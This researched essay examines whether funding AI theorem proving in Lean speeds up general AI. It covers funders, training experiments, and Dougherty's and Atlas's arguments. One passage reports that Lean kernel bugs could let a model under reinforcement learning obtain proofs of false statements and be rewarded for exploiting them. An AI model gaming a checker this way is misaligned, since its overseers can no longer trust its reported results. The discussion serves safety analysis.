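# How funders of AI for mathematics and Lean justify the AI capabilities they advance

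## Why funding AI theorem proving can also speed up general AI

AI theorem proving is the use of AI systems to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Much of this work uses Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements, programs and proofs for a computer to check. Mathematicians use Lean to confirm new results, and engineers use it for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that, for every possible input, a program or system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what it must or must not do.

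Several philanthropies, nonprofits and public bodies fund this work. The AI for Math Fund makes grants for AI tools that mathematicians can use. The Lean FRO (focused research organization) develops Lean itself. An FRO is a time-limited nonprofit, run like a startup, that builds a scientific tool or dataset as a public good. Atlas Computing, another nonprofit, and ARIA, a British government research funder, support such work with AI safety in mind. Not all of these bodies call themselves safety funders, and their reasons differ.

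A company that wants a more capable general AI model can train it using the software, data and proofs that theorem-proving grants fund. An unintended gain in general AI ability from work funded for another purpose is called a capability spillover. A grant for theorem proving may reduce risk or add to it, depending on how large the spillover is.

### How Lean checks a program

A complete Lean program, with a proof about it, can be this short:

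```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : double n % 2 = 0 := by
  unfold double
  omega
```

The first line defines a function that takes a natural number n and returns n + n. The theorem is the specification that, for every natural number n, dividing the result by 2 leaves no remainder. The last two lines are the proof. One replaces the name `double` with its definition, and the other calls `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic. The theorem covers every natural number, while a programmer could test the function on only finitely many.

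Users don't have to trust Lean's `omega` tactic, because it produces a full proof that the kernel, the small trusted part of Lean, accepts or rejects. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told the audience at a March 2026 talk that they need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). Several independent kernels exist, and anyone can write another.

The kernel cannot judge whether the specification is the right one. A function that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the theorem above just as well, since 0 is even. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, has a grander example: two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, compile without complaint and state something false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and the equation holds when every term is 0. Somebody has to read the statement.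 When OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

### One check, two uses

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of its source, so people can accept work from an AI system they do not trust. In February 2026, by de Moura's account, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a C compression library, to Lean. It then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, at every compression level and for every input under a gigabyte. Anyone who wants to rely on that property can read the theorem without reading the AI's proof. Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme in which AI outputs must come with checkable evidence that they meet a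 safety specification, would apply the same approach to outputs with far more serious consequences.

The other use is training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. If the model can easily score well without solving the problem, it learns to do that. Lean checks a proof and returns a pass or fail. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a system in which the model reasons at length and writes a proof, the software passes the proof to Lean, and the reward depends on whether the proof compiles. De Moura lists an "unfakeable evaluation metric" among the reasons to choose Lean.

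Engineers and companies training AI models both rely on Lean's kernel to reject wrong proofs, however persuasive they look. A funder who makes the kernel sounder or faster for engineers therefore also helps those companies.

"Unfakeable" is too strong, though. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed two kernel bugs that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found one with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and it did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The second bug did affect comparator. Skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account that Ramana Kumar used this bug in a published "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and that they pushed a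 fix an hour after receiving the formal report. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the flaw, but Kumar could attack it at the same time through a separate bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, has warned that reinforcement learning is very good at finding such backdoors. A model in training could well find one, and the reward would then train it to use the bug again. The signal is therefore harder to cheat than most, as long as people keep repairing the checker.

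### Three routes from proofs to general capability

Funding AI theorem proving can speed up general AI most directly by providing training environments and data. Mathlib, the community-built library of mathematics formalized in Lean, holds more than 200,000 theorems, and de Moura says every AI mathematics system trains on it. Autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics or natural-language requirements into a formal language such as Lean, can turn textbooks into more exercises that can be marked automatically. Better proof automation yields shorter proofs, which de Moura expects to be better training data and so lead to better AI provers. Because Lean is open source, its developers cannot limit these improvements to verification engineers.

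Funding AI theorem proving can also bring more people into general AI. Grants, courses and prizes can attract mathematicians who would otherwise have stayed out of AI, and people who learn to train provers can take that skill to a general AI laboratory. Private investment already encourages this movement. According to de Moura's talk, the start-ups Axiom and Harmonic, which build AI for mathematics, are valued at about $1.5 billion each. The talk also describes companies turning their mathematical systems towards program verification, so not all the movement is towards general AI. It is unknown how many people have moved in either direction, or whose grants led them to do so.

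The third route is automated AI research. An AI system that reasons better about mathematics and writes more reliable programs could do more of the work of designing the next AI system. In one of de Moura's demonstrations, ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 proved theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean, none of which he wrote. Software engineering of this kind makes up a good part of AI research, but the demonstration used existing agents and does not show that working in Lean made them any better at research.

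### What the training experiments found

The data route matters only if training a model on mathematics also makes it better at other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions in different ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, raised its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 29.7 to 40.6, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 42.6 to 57.7. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, also raised the science score, but it lowered the programming score to between 21 and 24 and made the model worse at following instructions.

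Reinforcement learning on mathematics can therefore improve other skills, but mathematics may not be special in this respect. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts at a time and changed only the kind of prompt and reward. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 58.5 to 82.9. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model that scored the replies without using correct answers, raised it to 82.3. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming came within about 1,000 prompts. If nearly any decent reinforcement learning produces the improvement, a funder who supplies more mathematics adds little, although a 4-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to what happens at a large laboratory after the easy gains are gone. The direction of the effect is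 also unsettled. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse.

Huan's and Yin's groups used ordinary questions with ordinary answers. Two other groups tested models trained on Lean itself, and both found losses in performance. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a Lean prover with the general mathematics model it was built from, using problems written in plain language. The prover was less accurate on both the MATH benchmark (78.7 per cent against 83.6) and a 2024 competition exam (11.0 against 16.7). Liang and colleagues blame reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail proofs, but their comparison cannot establish that. The prover was "distilled", which normally means that it had learned by imitating a larger model, and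 imitation caused the losses in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, which its developers made by training the general model Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. The base model called outside software correctly in 89.4 per cent of test cases, but after the Lean training this fell to 4.6 per cent. When the researchers then gave the Lean-trained model 100 worked examples of searching Mathlib for useful theorems, its score on unrelated tools, such as weather services and file systems, rose to 83.8 per cent.

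Chung and colleagues interpret this result as the recovery of a skill that specialization had suppressed, rather than as transfer from Lean to general ability. The evidence supports them. Qwen3-32B, the original base model, had written the tool calls in those 100 examples, and the repaired prover still scored below it. The repaired prover had also become worse at recognizing when no tool was needed. Another result in the paper may reflect a gain from Lean rewards. Before any repair, a version of the prover given further reinforcement learning on Lean data alone scored 18.1 per cent on the same test. The paper does not explain the difference between the two versions.

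None of these experiments tests the method a leading AI company would most likely use, which is to include Lean proofs as one part of a very large reinforcement-learning run on a general model. There is decent evidence that training on ordinary mathematics improves a model's other abilities, and also that other training data would improve them about as much. No experiment has shown a net gain from training on Lean, but none was well suited to detecting one.

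### A test for a grant

The usual defence of funding a technology that could help or harm is differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for an effort to delay dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. He argued that bans don't fully stop the development of commercially valuable technologies, but that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many powers had nanotechnology weapons, and he counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security.

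In the same passage, Bostrom named superintelligence as a technology worth having early because it could help with the other dangers. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) suspected that few people would still agree, and took the example as a sign of how unstable the category is. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Nielsen found that well-informed people call the same technology obviously defensive or obviously offensive, which worried him because funders were already basing decisions on the label. He didn't offer a replacement, but advised re-examining each case regularly with independent evaluators.

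AI theorem proving fits the label badly, being protective when an engineer verifies a cryptographic library and a general capability when a company trains a chatbot on the proofs. A rough inequality makes the trade-off explicit without the label. A grant passes if

v × B > c × H

where v is the number of months by which the grant brings forward useful verification, c is the number of months by which it brings forward dangerous AI capability, B is the benefit of having verification a month earlier, and H is the harm of having the dangerous capability a month earlier.

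Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant brings verification forward by six months, and that getting dangerous capability a month earlier does 20 times as much harm as getting verification a month earlier does good. With B set to 1, the benefit is 6. If the grant brings dangerous capability forward by a tenth of a month, the harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the grant passes. If the shift is half a month, the harm is 10 and the grant fails. The break-even point is 0.3 months, or about nine days. Nobody can measure a nine-day shift in when a technology arrives, so with a harm ratio like this one, whether the grant passes depends on a judgement about c that no experiment will settle.

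Both v and c are counterfactual effects, meaning what changes because of the grant. A funder who dismisses the danger because others would have built the tool anyway has to dismiss the benefit for the same reason. The inequality also makes early work look better than it should, because it treats B as constant. Verification may be worth very little if it arrives after the danger it was meant to contain, which is why Bostrom cared about the order in which technologies are developed.

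How large v can be depends partly on whether general AI will learn to prove theorems unaided. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that general reasoning models did much worse than specialized provers and concludes that proving skill does not readily emerge from general ability. If so, dedicated funding saves a meaningful amount of time. In *LeanCat* (2025), however, the general model GPT-5.2 beat specialized provers on problems in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. GPT-5.2 worked as an agent with at most four rounds of revision, while the specialized provers had 32 attempts each. The zlib proof, also produced by a general-purpose system, is even harder to reconcile with a large v.

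### The dispute of December 2024

Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors, and XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, announced the AI for Math Fund in December 2024. A commenter on an online forum that carried the announcement wrote that it was not clear anyone should want to advance AI for mathematics at all. Someone replied that such work was critical for guaranteed safe AI and for other safety agendas that do not simply extend current methods, and that, although every AI advance carries risk, this one seemed better than most spending on general capabilities.

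That last claim may well be true, but it does little to justify a grant. A grant with c at half a month fails the test in the invented example above, even if c would have been three months for some other project. The comparison would matter if the money had otherwise gone to general AI. But XTX Markets directs its philanthropy mainly to mathematics education and research, so the money would more likely have gone there.

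The sceptical side then asked whether better mathematical AI would speed up automated machine-learning research and bring on an intelligence explosion sooner, meaning a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems. The defence conceded that it plausibly would, but said that programming ability would too and was the bigger factor. That ranking is probably right, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code, and Yin and colleagues got their programming gains without any special help from mathematics. But mathematical ability would still contribute, and the two abilities are hard to separate in a programming language like Lean. The fund invited proposals on generating verifiable code, and Tom Kalil, who heads Renaissance Philanthropy, named the reasoning capability of AI systems among the things that AI and mathematics together could advance.

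A sceptic in the thread also worried that the fund would redirect mathematically inclined people towards AI capabilities, and would mostly attract an unreflective "full-steam-ahead" type. No one who replied addressed this or gave evidence about who was likely to apply. It may be the hardest objection to dismiss, since the fund offered to pay for courses and community-building, among other things. The same sceptic doubted that the fund mattered much, except perhaps by slightly accelerating something that Google DeepMind would soon finish. If so, c and v are both close to zero, and the grants are harmless mainly because they are redundant. But the fund asked for projects "unlikely to occur under business-as-usual conditions", and to the extent that it found them, both c and v are higher.

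Most of the remaining argument was about guaranteed safe AI. Sceptics called it too speculative to count. Defenders answered that engineers already use closely related methods for assurance, and challenged the sceptics to name a less speculative way of dealing with superintelligence. The defenders are right about existing practice. De Moura cites proofs about Amazon's Cedar and Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, which support a modest B, in safer software. But these proofs are weak evidence for the larger hope, because people can write down a specification for a cryptographic routine, and nobody has yet written one for safe conduct by an advanced AI in the open world. The challenge to name something better does not fill that gap, since this approach could fail even if all the alternatives are hopeless.

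One sceptic in the exchange proposed building the safety guarantees first and plugging in AI capabilities once they arise anyway. The reply was that this was already the plan, and that it needs at least some non-trivial advances in AI capability. That was a fair reply in 2024. Since then, a general-purpose model has verified a compression library, and de Moura has concluded that the barrier is now the platform's readiness rather than AI capability. If he is right, the sceptic's order of work looks better than it did, and a safety-minded donor has more reason to fund specifications and sound checkers than stronger provers. Even then, there would be some spillover into general AI capabilities, because models can also train on a good public library of specifications.

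## The AI for Math Fund and the Lean FRO: public tools for mathematics

The AI for Math Fund presents itself as a funder of mathematics, not of AI safety. Sarah Constantin's *AI for Math Fund announcement* (2024), which publicized the first call for applications, gave the sum on offer as $9.2 million. By September 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy had announced $18 million in grants to 29 projects. In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets added $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. Their announcement misprints the year as 2025. Of the new money, $10.5 million was for another round of grants of $100,000 to $1 million each, and the rest was for micro-grants and field-building.

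The titles of the first projects suggest that most concern mathematics rather than software. According to MIT News, David Roe and Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to connect a large number theory database to Mathlib. An exception is at the University of York, where Pedro Ribeiro and Frank Soboczenski want AI to prove the mathematical conjectures behind checks that software behaves as intended. The university's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025) reports their grant, which was less than one per cent of the $18 million. Other grants may help verification indirectly, since engineers can also use better proof tools. Constantin's call also encouraged applications on formal verification.

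### Two tests for a grant

Renaissance Philanthropy looks for projects that are less likely to happen under business as usual and that could advance the whole field. In its list of 2025 winners, it describes the gap it wants to fill as important work that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive" to do.

The business-as-usual test favours grants with a large counterfactual effect. Suppose Google DeepMind would release a certain dataset of formalized theorems in three months anyway. A grant to build the same dataset today would bring forward whatever depends on it, good or bad, by at most three months. If nobody else would build the dataset for three years, the grant could bring the good and bad effects forward by three years. In the inequality above, v and c rise together, so passing the test is not evidence that a grant is safe.

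The test may screen out dangerous projects by accident, but it may also let some through. AI companies spend heavily on whatever makes their models more capable, so a project that none of them will pay for may be of little use to them. That is plausible for some of the grants, such as one for documentation. But a company may also decline to build something because its competitors would benefit just as much. AI companies train on Mathlib, for example, which volunteers built.

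According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page, grantees must make all code, datasets and research outputs open-access. The fund aims to increase the size, diversity and quality of datasets for training AI models, and it offers seed grants of up to $100,000 for, among other things, data to train or evaluate AI systems on mathematics. Training data has the weakest connection to safety of anything the fund supports. Training a model on theorems about prime numbers helps an engineer verify a payment system only if the model's skill carries over to software.

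The fund also pays students between $20,000 and $30,000 to spend ten weeks with the winning teams. A sceptic in the forum dispute of December 2024 was worried about this kind of recruitment. The first students finished in August 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether they will stay in mathematics or go to AI companies.

### Kalil's case for AI proof tools

At the fund's launch, Tom Kalil listed better AI reasoning among the benefits he hoped for. Because this benefit is intended, "capability spillover" is not quite the right term for it.

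Four months later, in April 2025, Kalil made a case based largely on security in *Proof Positive*. He began with researchers at Imperial College London who, while formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had found that a missing symbol invalidated an argument published in 1965. He argued that an AI that could find such errors could also help programmers write "foolproof, hack-proof code", check encryption protocols before attackers exploited them, and speed up work on encryption that resists quantum computers. He also expected it to make self-driving cars and aviation controls safer.

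Some of this is realistic, but "hack-proof" is an overstatement, because a proof covers only the properties in the specification. *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis*, a 2026 post that Quinn Dougherty co-wrote, gives the example of libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library. The company Symbolic Software found serious vulnerabilities in it, all unrelated to the properties its developers had verified.

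The security argument also depends on the advance in AI reasoning that Kalil had welcomed at the launch. He wrote that AI could not yet reason like a mathematician, and that researchers were trying to change that. If they succeed, there is no reason to expect companies to use the ability only for security. Kalil's timetable soon stopped being a good reason to regard this risk as remote. He thought AI able to produce new proofs at the frontier of mathematics was years away, but thirteen months after his essay, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had autonomously proved nine results from the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

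Kalil's essay does not discuss the risks of more capable AI. Nor do Constantin's call, the launch statement by XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, or the fund's announcements and grant terms. None of them argues that the danger is small or that the benefits outweigh it. A funder of mathematics could argue that the benefits outweigh the danger without mentioning safety benefits, by counting faster mathematical discovery as the benefit B, but it would still have to weigh B against the harm H.

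XTX also has a financial interest in AI. The XTX Markets news page lists a Financial News article headlined "XTX Markets looks for AI gems after striking gold with Anthropic". The page does not give the size or date of the investment. Anthropic develops the Claude models and has published results in Lean. XTX's venture arm, XTX Ventures, invests in young AI companies. With such holdings, XTX could profit if better mathematical tools led to better AI systems, but that does not show why it gives. The firm was a large donor to mathematics education years before it started the fund.

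### The Lean FRO and its donors

Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023 under Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations. According to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page, the Lean FRO has a five-year mission to make Lean work at larger scale, improve its usability, documentation and proof automation, and make it self-sustaining. Its targets include enabling Lean to handle proofs a million lines long and letting people share and reuse proofs without relying on anyone's reputation.

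The Lean FRO lists AI-assisted theorem proving among the uses of Lean it wants to make more accessible, along with mathematics research and software and hardware verification. It therefore intends AI developers to use Lean, but it does not say it wants to advance general AI. Its supporters include Gerko, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation and Simons Foundation International.

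In July 2025 Gerko gave $10 million, half to the Lean FRO and half to Mathlib. The Lean FRO's half was meant to make Lean easier to use through natural language. Mathlib's half funded a new Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy, which hires professional reviewers because volunteers could no longer keep up with the library's growth. In *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, Renaissance Philanthropy promises definitions useful for programming, which could help verification engineers, and "key datasets and infrastructure for future AI tools". Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research, welcomed the gift as a way to help mathematicians solve advanced problems with confidence and rigour. His statement did not mention AI risk.

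It is hard to say how much difference the Lean FRO's donors have made. De Moura created Lean in 2013, Mathlib began in 2017, and volunteers finished moving Mathlib to the current version of Lean in the month the FRO began. An AI company in 2023 could have trained on all of that without the FRO. But according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), Lean had no comparable alternative by April 2026. If the FRO would have had to stop work without a particular gift, that gift could have had a large effect on verification and on AI capabilities.

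Companies that depend on Lean also have a commercial reason to fund it. Harmonic, an AI mathematics start-up, first donated to the Lean FRO in February 2026, and Amazon made the largest donation in the FRO's history that July. A further charitable gift makes less difference the more these companies are willing to pay.

### Amazon's reasons

Amazon did not disclose the amount of its donation, but it explained its reasons. AI agents increasingly move money, approve claims and operate critical infrastructure, and Amazon argues that testing them is no longer enough, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Its AgentCore service lets customers set rules for what an agent may do, and Amazon uses Lean to prove that the language for writing those rules is correct. This is a real but limited safety use of Lean, because the proof does not prevent a harmful payment if a customer's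 rules allow it.

Amazon also said it supports an outside organization instead of developing Lean itself because customers, auditors and regulators can inspect tools that a community governs. People trust a proof more easily when they can examine the software that checked it. Amazon's own engineers also benefit, because more Lean users produce more libraries and finished proofs that they can use. One of its scientists used a language model with Lean to verify the Aurora database's repair protocol in a fraction of the time it would have taken by hand.

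In the same announcement, Amazon credits Lean with a "pivotal role in the development of AI reasoning capabilities". It says that generating formal proofs in Lean has been key to training models that make fewer errors, and that these models now solve research-level problems. Amazon counts this advance in AI capabilities in Lean's favour and mentions no downside. It gives no figures. The small training experiments described earlier found no net gain in general ability from Lean, but none of them resembled a large company's training, which Amazon may know more about from its own work. Amazon was also praising a project it had just funded, which is a reason for some caution about the word "pivotal".

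In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura argued that a vendor has a conflict of interest if it provides both the AI and the verification, and that no single vendor should control the platform. Amazon sells AI services and is now the FRO's largest single donor. It also employs de Moura, who is both a vice president at Amazon Web Services and the FRO's chief architect (Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, 2026). These ties don't give Amazon control of Lean, since anyone can copy Lean's code and check proofs with kernels that other people wrote. But Amazon could influence which features the FRO builds next, and independent kernels wouldn't prevent that.

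### How AI companies use Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, using Lean and Mathlib. It learned by attempting proofs that Lean then checked, and is the clearest case of a leading company using Lean for training. A year later, Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver, both using Lean.

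In 2026, companies that build general-purpose models began publishing Lean proofs alongside new mathematics. According to the Lean FRO's timeline, in August OpenAI provided Lean certificates and announced progress on ten research-level problems, and Anthropic formalized new results about the Riemann zeta function. In September, Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the Imperial College researchers in Kalil's example had also set out to formalize. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped lower a bound on the gaps between prime numbers to 186, and that result also came with a Lean formalization.

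In these later cases the companies used Lean to let outsiders check their results. The results show how well general models can now write Lean, but not whether training on Lean improved their other abilities. De Moura overstated Lean's role when he wrote in February 2026 that every major AI system with a medal-level result at the Olympiad had used it. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold standard with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The companies may have used Lean somewhere in training those models, but a model clearly does not need to write Lean to reason at that level. This counts against the idea that AI companies could not have made progress without Lean.

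### Open tools and the race between AI companies

De Moura worries about bugs in AI-written code and about attackers who corrupt a model's training data to plant vulnerabilities. He would let AI move fast but require proof that its work is correct, and he says the answer is "not to slow AI down". He argues that verified software is a permanent public good that "raises the floor for everyone".

One of de Moura's examples shows how verification could speed up AI development. A company that writes the low-level programs for running machine-learning calculations on new hardware now spends months testing them. If an AI could write and verify such a program in one pass, de Moura expects the wait to shrink to hours. Amazon already uses Lean in the software that prepares programs for its own AI chips. Neither de Moura nor Amazon presents faster AI development as a drawback, but a funder who thinks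 advanced AI is arriving too quickly would have to count it as one, even if every program were correct.

Free, neutral infrastructure is also more useful to organisations with more computing power and expertise. A large AI company can run millions of proof attempts through Lean and train on the results, while a hospital's software team may have nobody who can write a specification.

Closing Lean would not solve this, because the large companies could afford to build their own proof checkers. Outsiders would then have to take those companies' word for their results. When Anthropic published its work on the zeta function, the proofs passed checks by the public tool Comparator, so mathematicians did not have to trust Anthropic's own checking. Such independent checking is a good reason to keep the checker open, but a much weaker reason to pay for training data, which AI companies can use without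 making their work easier to inspect. A donor can support an open checker without paying for training data, and can also choose the application, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme did in May 2026 when it directed its mathematical toolkit towards cybersecurity.

### Dougherty's objection

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI security, has argued that money for Lean will not make AI more secure by itself. In *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Dougherty wrote that the flow of venture capital into formal methods, "especially Lean", "doesn't turn into AI security gains by default". People would have to deliberately apply the new verification systems to security problems. In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026), Dougherty proposed assuming that gains in formal methods would not reach AI security, partly to provoke readers into proving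 that wrong.

The objection is to private investment, not to the AI for Math Fund or gifts to the Lean FRO. The private sums are much larger. Harmonic's third major funding round alone raised $120 million, nearly four times what the AI for Math Fund has committed in total. But part of the argument also applies to the charities, because they too expect their support for mathematics to benefit security.

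*How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis* argues that the benefit might not follow, because a prover trained on mathematics could be poor at the work that security needs. A mathematical theorem is usually short to state and rests on a few standard definitions, but its proof may need an ingenious idea. Proofs about software tend to consist of elementary steps, but the statement has to describe an entire codebase. Programmers also change their code constantly, so they need proofs that they can update quickly and with few resources, whereas a mathematician can wait weeks for a proof that nobody will need to repeat. The post acknowledges one counterexample, an AI-assisted proof about sphere packing that ran to hundreds of thousands of lines and must have raised some of the same problems of scale.

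Events in 2026 partly support both sides. The zlib proof suggests that the gap between mathematics and software is narrower than described in the post, at least for a program with a clear specification. Amazon's work on agents is a security gain from Lean, but Amazon had to assign engineers to that particular problem, as Dougherty says is necessary.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* bases its advice to philanthropists on this objection. It recommends placing verification engineers in companies and city governments, training more of them worldwide, and paying rewards for bugs found in proof checkers such as Lean. These grants would still help AI companies a little, because a sounder checker also provides a better training signal, but most of the money would go toward protecting systems people already depend on.

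Neither the fund nor the Lean FRO appears to have answered Dougherty directly. The closest thing to a reply is a new focused research organization that Convergent Research is preparing under Mike Dodds, of the verification company Galois. It would build tools to help people work out and write down what their software should do. *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis* says that none of the AI mathematics companies seems to be working on this problem. When the post appeared, the organization had begun work but was still raising money.

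In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), Dougherty mentioned some loose ideas for combining two approaches to AI programming, one that searches over the structure of a program and one that gains from more computing power. Dougherty declined to publish them, unconvinced that they would help defence more than AI capabilities in general. A grantee with the same doubts would still have to publish the results under the AI for Math Fund's terms.

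## Atlas Computing: advancing only the capabilities that reduce risk

Evan Miyazono founded Atlas Computing in October 2023, after leading research at Protocol Labs, the company that created the Filecoin storage network. By April 2024 the nonprofit had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. *Announcing Atlas Computing* (Miyazono, 2024) gives its purpose as advancing AI capabilities that are "asymmetrically risk-reducing". This is an argument from differential technological development, which neither the AI for Math Fund nor the Lean FRO makes. Atlas claims that its tools would help defenders more than attackers, which leaves open that they could still do some harm.

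### Specification, solution, checker

In Atlas's design, a user first writes a specification that lists at least the basic safety requirements any acceptable answer must meet. The user then examines what the specification permits, using tools that are not learned models. A separate AI system produces a candidate solution and evidence that it meets the specification. Finally, a checker that is also not a learned model accepts or rejects the evidence. For software, the evidence could be a proof and the checker could be Lean's kernel.

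Atlas Computing compares this with Constitutional AI, a training method in which people write principles and a language model applies them. In that method, people act as legislators, but their laws are so nuanced that a language model has to act as both executive and judge. Atlas would have a fixed program do some of the judging, since a persuasive answer cannot influence it. The program can judge only requirements that someone has stated precisely, so Atlas offers it as a safety baseline to use alongside other methods.

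This design can fail when a specification leaves something out. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write verified software, uses a toy bank with a specification that a newly opened account must have a balance of zero. An AI could write a program and prove that it meets this specification, and the checker would accept the proof. But the program could still erase every other customer's account whenever somebody opened a new one, because this specification alone doesn't rule that out. A further specification can forbid it, provided somebody thinks of it.

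Atlas also wanted to try the design outside software, so it proposed a competition to forecast chemical toxicity. The aim was to show that a list of biological effects could serve as a specification for a physical system. This would have been a harder test than software, because no proof checker can establish what a molecule does in the body. But Atlas's later work has mostly concerned software and controls on computer hardware.

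### The case for verified software

Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a two-page paper from early 2024, starts from the premise that an AI able to repair software flaws can help attackers more than defenders. Such an AI may also be able to exploit the flaws, and attackers can use an exploit immediately, while defenders have to get the repair onto every affected machine. This part of the argument has held up. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, notes that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from public release after the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

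With verified software, defenders would not have to find flaws one at a time, because a proof rules out every flaw of the kind that the specification covers. But they would still have to install it, and a hospital might take longer to replace an old system with a verified one than to apply a patch. The hospital would be exposed in the meantime. After the replacement, it would no longer have to fix each new flaw of that kind before attackers could exploit it.

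According to the paper, verification has been too expensive for all but the simplest or most critical parts of a system, and AI could make it widespread in "years not decades". AI tools would draft specifications from ordinary language, help people find gaps in them, and write the programs and proofs.

The last step in the paper's argument is the hope that once verification is cheap and easy, it will divert AI research from risky general capabilities. Miyazono (2024) similarly wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* that if Atlas could show that products with provable safety properties are rewarding to build, it could "direct R&D attention on asymmetrically defensive capabilities rather than risky ones". This amounts to saying that c is negative in the inequality above, so a grant that delays dangerous AI passes the test however large the harm H is.

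### HACMS and the price of verified code

The paper's best evidence that verification stops attackers comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. At the start of the project, professional hackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was memory safe, which rules out a large family of attacks, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthenticated sender. The hackers were then given the full source code and six weeks to break in, but they could not.

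DARPA repeated the exercise on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. This time it gave the hackers access to the part of the software that ran the camera. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they could not get from there into anything else, even in a test with two pilots on board.

Atlas's paper overstates the result by saying that the aircraft stayed secure against attackers with physical access. Fisher and colleagues considered only programming errors, excluding physical access from their threat model and assuming that the hardware was correct. The project also can't show how much of the protection came from the proofs, because the engineers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided its mission software into partitions. It is still good evidence that software designed for verification can keep out skilled remote attackers, but human specialists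 did the work, so it isn't evidence that AI can make such software cheaply.

The paper reports that verified code in one project cost roughly twice as much as a comparable unverified system. This is its only cost figure, and the only source is a video. If a doubling were typical, price alone would hardly explain why verification is so rare in power stations and hospitals, where failures cost far more. After speaking to people at Amazon Web Services, DARPA and several other American agencies, Miyazono concluded that the main obstacle was a shortage of specialists. In a talk a year later, *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (2025), he suggested that AI could soon make up for the shortage.

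### Does verification draw research away from general AI?

AI has since become much better at verification, but mainly through general-purpose models. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) presents 12,504 specifications and tests whether off-the-shelf language models can write programs and prove that they meet the specifications. The models succeeded on 27 per cent of tasks in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 82 per cent in Dafny. Verus and Dafny use automatic solvers to fill in much of the proof, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of it.

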